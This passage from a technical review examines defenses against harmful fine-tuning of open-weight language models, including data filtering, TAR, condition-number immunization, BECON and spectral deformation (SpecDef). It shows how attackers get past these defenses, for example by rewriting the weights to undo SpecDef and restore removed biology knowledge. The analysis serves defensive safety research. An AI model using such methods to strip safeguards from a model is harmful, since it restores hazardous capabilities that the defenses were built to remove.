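*Deep Ignorance* states an explicit attacker budget, so its claim can be refuted. As with TAR, though, nobody can enforce that budget. An image attacker who exceeds 8/255 eventually has to change what the picture shows, whereas an attacker who runs extra fine-tuning steps gives up very little.

Filtering does much better than TAR at removing a capability instead of obstructing access to it. In some failed attacks on TAR, unstable early steps disrupted the attacker's gradients. A filtered model has no component that could cause such disruption, because it is an ordinary network trained in the usual way on less text. A failed attack on a filtered model is therefore better evidence that the capability is absent than a failed attack on TAR, although the attacker may still have used poor settings or too little data.

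But the surviving image defenses also dealt with the worst case within the attacker's budget. For an open-weight model, that is the most harmful set of weights an attacker can reach. Filtering starts the attacker further from those weights, but it does not train the model to resist fine-tuning or limit how fast fine-tuning can proceed. Although document filtering produced a thirtyfold gap in pretraining computation, Rathi and Radford's filtered model was only 1.5 times harder to restore than an unlearned model.

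O'Brien and colleagues tried to make relearning harder by adding false information about biology to the training data. This slowed the attacks slightly on one test, but on others it more often raised the models' scores. DETER is closer to PGD training because it works directly against the unwanted knowledge, but it doesn't simulate an attacker either.

The main weakness in the evidence for filtering is that no independent group has tested *Deep Ignorance* with an adaptive attack, so it does not yet count as a surviving defense. Good results in the designers' own tests are not enough, because TAR had those too.

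### Does the low cost matter?

Filtering's small effect on general benchmarks is little reason to doubt its durability, since a large loss of accuracy did not separate the image defenses that survived from those that failed. The small effect is also unsurprising, because a language model can do without a few specialised biology papers and still learn history, law and common sense from everything else. PGD training, by contrast, often makes a network give up clues that help it classify ordinary images.

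Filtering isn't yet a counterexample to the rule, because its durability is unproven. It also requires more than the 0.83% figure covers, because a developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, and adding one to an existing model means retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for all their pretraining runs, even though their models were small by current standards.

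Filtering also makes models less useful to people with legitimate questions in neighbouring fields. In the billion-weight model that Glarou and Jaggi trained on document-filtered data, the loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for other subjects. The unintended increase for biology was about a third of the intended increase for medicine, but it would barely show in an average over many subjects. Document filtering also made refusals harder to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered one refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without individual medical words did not have this problem, so more precise filtering may avoid some of these problems.

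## Guarantees on how slowly a model can be fine-tuned

The evidence for TAR and data filtering is that attacks failed within some number of steps. A proof would be stronger, as it is for images, but it would have to show that nobody can make a released model harmful with less than a stated amount of work. Nobody has proved this. Some researchers have tried to prove that fine-tuning must be slow, using classical results on how the shape of a loss surface limits gradient descent.

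### Why a badly scaled loss slows training

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is

L = ½(100x² + y²)

The loss is lowest at x = y = 0. Its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 here. The surface looks like a long valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor.

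With a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. At η = 0.03, x goes from 1 to −2 to 4 to −8, so training diverges. Training converges only if η is below 0.02. At η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by 1% per step and takes 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

If the curvature in x were 10,000, the learning rate would have to be 100 times lower, and the same progress in y would take about 23,000 steps. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the flat direction.

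This slowness depends on how the model is parameterized. Substituting u = 10x changes the loss to ½(u² + y²), which has condition number 1, so gradient descent can reach the minimum in a single step.

### Condition-number immunization

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, tried to give harmful tasks a large condition number and other tasks a small one. They started from a standard bound for gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss:

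‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · ‖w₀ − w*‖²

Here w₀ is the attacker's starting point, wₜ is the position after t steps and w* is the best solution. When κ is large, the factor 1 − 1/κ is close to 1, so the right-hand side shrinks slowly.

The attacker keeps the released model's internal features fixed and trains only a new final layer. In the theory, the features are also linear, meaning the model computes them by multiplying each input by a matrix θ. The designer picks a θ that scales the harmful data badly and the other data well. This is impossible if both datasets vary most in the same directions, in the same order.

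Zheng and colleagues proved that a small enough update using one of their penalties always raises κ for the harmful task, and that an update using the other always lowers κ for the ordinary task. Training applies both penalties together with the ordinary loss, and they acknowledge that the two guarantees may not hold when the penalties are combined. The guarantees also concern the designer's training and do not establish how many steps an attack will take.

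In a test on house prices, the method raised κ for the "harmful" task by a factor of 19 and lowered it for the other task by about the same factor. Results on deep networks were mixed. For ResNet18, an image classifier, κ for the harmful task (recognising car models) rose by a factor of only 2.4, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 68.24% to 62.36%. For a vision transformer, κ rose eightfold and accuracy improved slightly.

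Someone attacking the house-price model doesn't need gradient descent. With 79 input values per house, ordinary least squares gives the best final layer from a formula, and a modest increase in κ hardly affects that calculation.

Another problem with the bound is that it guarantees the attacker a minimum amount of progress, by limiting how far they can still be from the solution, whereas a defender needs a maximum. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and concludes that a large κ is necessary but not sufficient for slow training. The two-weight example shows why it isn't sufficient. The loss is 50.5 at x = y = 1, and one step at η = 0.01 lowers it to 0.49, although y has barely moved. An attacker who needs a low loss but not the exact minimum has nearly finished.

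Nguyen and colleagues derived a bound in the direction a defender needs. For plain gradient descent at all but very low learning rates, it has the form

loss after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ · initial loss − a weighted sum of squared gradients

where both losses are measured from the minimum. In the example, the first term after one step is 49 and the second is 99. The bound is therefore −50, which is true but useless. (The published formula leaves out the gradient at the starting point, presumably by mistake, since the example would then contradict it.)

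To get a useful bound, the defender must also keep the gradients small. The proposed method, BECON, therefore trains the model so that the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights, and increases an estimate of κ. In the reported experiments, BECON resists harmful fine-tuning of language models and largely preserves their usefulness. But the bound requires small gradients throughout the attack, and BECON's training makes them small only near the start. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks don't have, so it explains BECON's design but doesn't guarantee how long any real language model will resist.

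### Spectral deformation

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to raise the curvature of a full-size language model without changing its answers. An earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues), presented the idea as a lock on all further training. It compared such locks to digital rights management, which the law forbids people to bypass.

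A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the matrix's singular values are those amounts. The method, SpecDef, changes them once, before release:

1. Choose a few layers of the network.
2. In each, multiply the largest singular values by a big number α.
3. Next to each, add a linear layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 2. Adding a second weight of 1 doesn't change the output. With α = 1,000, the weights become 2,000 and 0.001, and the output is still twice the input. But if the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the largest curvature rises from 5 to 4 million, so the highest stable learning rate falls from 0.4 to 0.0000005.

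The main theorem extends this to deep networks. Part of the Hessian, the matrix of all the curvatures, is a product of three matrices A, W and C, where W is one layer's weight matrix and the other two depend on the data and the rest of the network. The theorem states that

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

where σ₁(W) is W's largest singular value, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the cosines measure how well the directions that the matrices stretch line up. If the other factors stay above zero, the designer can make the bound as large as desired by raising σ₁(W). In small test networks with σ₁(W) = 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true curvature 580. If a cosine is zero, the bound is zero too and guarantees nothing. Applying it to the training loss also requires the model to be far from having learned the attacker's task, because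 another term can offset the effect near the end of training.

### From curvature to training time

The theorem is about curvature, so a claim about training time requires further assumptions. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker starts from the released weights, follows gradients and keeps the learning rate low enough to converge. They analyse gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated version, which has the best possible worst-case convergence rate among methods that use only gradients, and extend the analysis to some optimizers that estimate curvature. They exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill one, which means training a new model to imitate it.

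For Nesterov's method on a bowl-shaped loss, their formula for the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so 10,000 times the curvature means 100 times as many steps. They present this as the number of steps an attacker needs, but the derivation shows only that this many steps are enough. Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap in the earlier bound.

The practical argument is simpler. Many language models stop learning when the learning rate is below about 10⁻⁶. If the curvature makes training diverge at every higher rate, no usable rate is left. This threshold comes from experiments, not the theorem, and it varies between models. An unfiltered model from the *Deep Ignorance* project needed a rate ten times higher.

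### The experiments

The main test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, from which an unlearning method had removed the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these questions above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count a run as diverged when a standard measure of the model's error in predicting text doubles. They treat divergence as a success for the defense because it leaves the attacker with a broken model. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one point.

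A multiplier too small to make training diverge can help the attacker, because larger singular values also produce larger gradients, which may speed up training. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the ordinary model took about 290 steps to reach the target harmfulness score. With α = 10,000, at least one of three runs reached it within about 20 steps. Every run diverged at every learning rate only when α was 1,000,000. SpecDef also resisted three optimizers that adjust for curvature or for the geometry of the weights, though resisting the strongest, Muon, required α = 100,000.

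The same paper independently tests two defenses from earlier sections. Ordinary fine-tuning brought a TAR model above 60% on the biology questions in 66 to 126 steps at four of the five learning rates, well below TAR's revised limit of 500. The strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model passed 60% in about 126 steps at the highest learning rate, but at the next-highest rate it was still at 47.6% after 510 steps. These attacks varied only the learning rate, so they were not adaptive. O'Brien and colleagues had found clues in the answer choices of many of these questions, so some of the filtered model's gain may have come from learning to exploit them.

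SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to release weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope that later versions can slow only chosen tasks.

### Rewriting the weights

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it. The attacker can rewrite the weights so that the model gives the same outputs but has lower curvature, much as u replaced 10x in the two-weight example. If the largest singular value in the network is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large.

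This trade-off favours the attacker. With M = 1,000,000, tripling the model's size lowers the value to 100, and making it six times as large lowers the value to 10. If the defender squares M, raising it to a trillion, the attacker only has to double k to compensate.

Another theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. If the data are bounded and the parts of the network between its weight matrices don't amplify signals much, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. Every defense that works by raising curvature this way is therefore open to the same kind of rewriting. Data filtering doesn't depend on curvature, so it isn't vulnerable to this rewriting.

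Tests on real models supported this. After the rewriting, a Llama model with one layer deformed at α = 1,000,000,000 passed 60% accuracy on the biology questions in 30 steps. Rosati and colleagues also deformed every layer of the 360-million-weight SmolLM2, which more than doubled its size. Undoing this multiplied the size again by about four at α = 100,000 and, they estimated, by ten at α = 10,000,000, although the final count of 4.99 billion weights is only 5.7 times the deformed model's 876 million. Even in the most demanding case, training used 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

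The theorem shows that these resources are enough for rewriting to work, but it doesn't rule out attacks that need less. Rosati and colleagues argue, without proof, that such attacks are unlikely. They conclude that convergence-rate control cannot provide security against capable attackers, though it may stop people from removing a model's safeguards by accident.

### How these bounds differ from certificates

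Written side by side, the two kinds of guarantee are:

- Certificate: for every input within ε of x, the model gives the same answer.
- Fine-tuning bound: for every training procedure in a stated class, starting from the released weights, reaching the harmful task takes at least T steps.

A certificate holds against any search method because it proves that no adversarial example exists in the region it covers. A fine-tuning bound limits only some ways of reaching the harmful weights, which still exist. Among image defenses, it most resembles gradient masking, except that here someone has tried to prove that the masking works against particular optimizers.

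An attacker also sacrifices less by going outside a fine-tuning bound than by exceeding ε. Rewriting a model's weights takes extra memory and computing time, but the resulting model gives the same answers as the original.

Even if a model could not be fine-tuned at all, attackers would have other options. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* points out that an attacker could distill a model that resists fine-tuning into a new one that doesn't, and proposes a way to make this harder. Because SpecDef preserves the model's outputs, any jailbreak that worked before it was applied still works.

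A guarantee closer to a certificate would cover any algorithm that changes the weights within a given amount of computation. Proving that no fast algorithm exists is extremely hard, which is why most of cryptography relies on unproven assumptions. *Secret Coordinates*, a student project by Choi at MIT, uses a secret key to choose how the weights are written, so that editing them is easier with the key than without it. Choi proves such a gap for one narrow kind of edit to a two-layer linear model. Apple's *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* instead exploits differences between the requirements for running a network and for training one. It also warns that attackers who can see all the weights can reverse simple structural defenses.

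### Independent tests

No independent group appears to have published an attack on SpecDef. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, but none of them had been spectrally deformed. All the known adaptive attacks came from SpecDef's designers. Several failed, including those that used the three specialised optimizers, but rewriting the weights succeeded.

In an outside check of the theory behind condition-number immunization, Nguyen and colleagues showed that the method's convergence bound doesn't guarantee slow training. The check did not include an attack on the trained models. So far, only Nguyen and colleagues have tested BECON, their replacement for the method.
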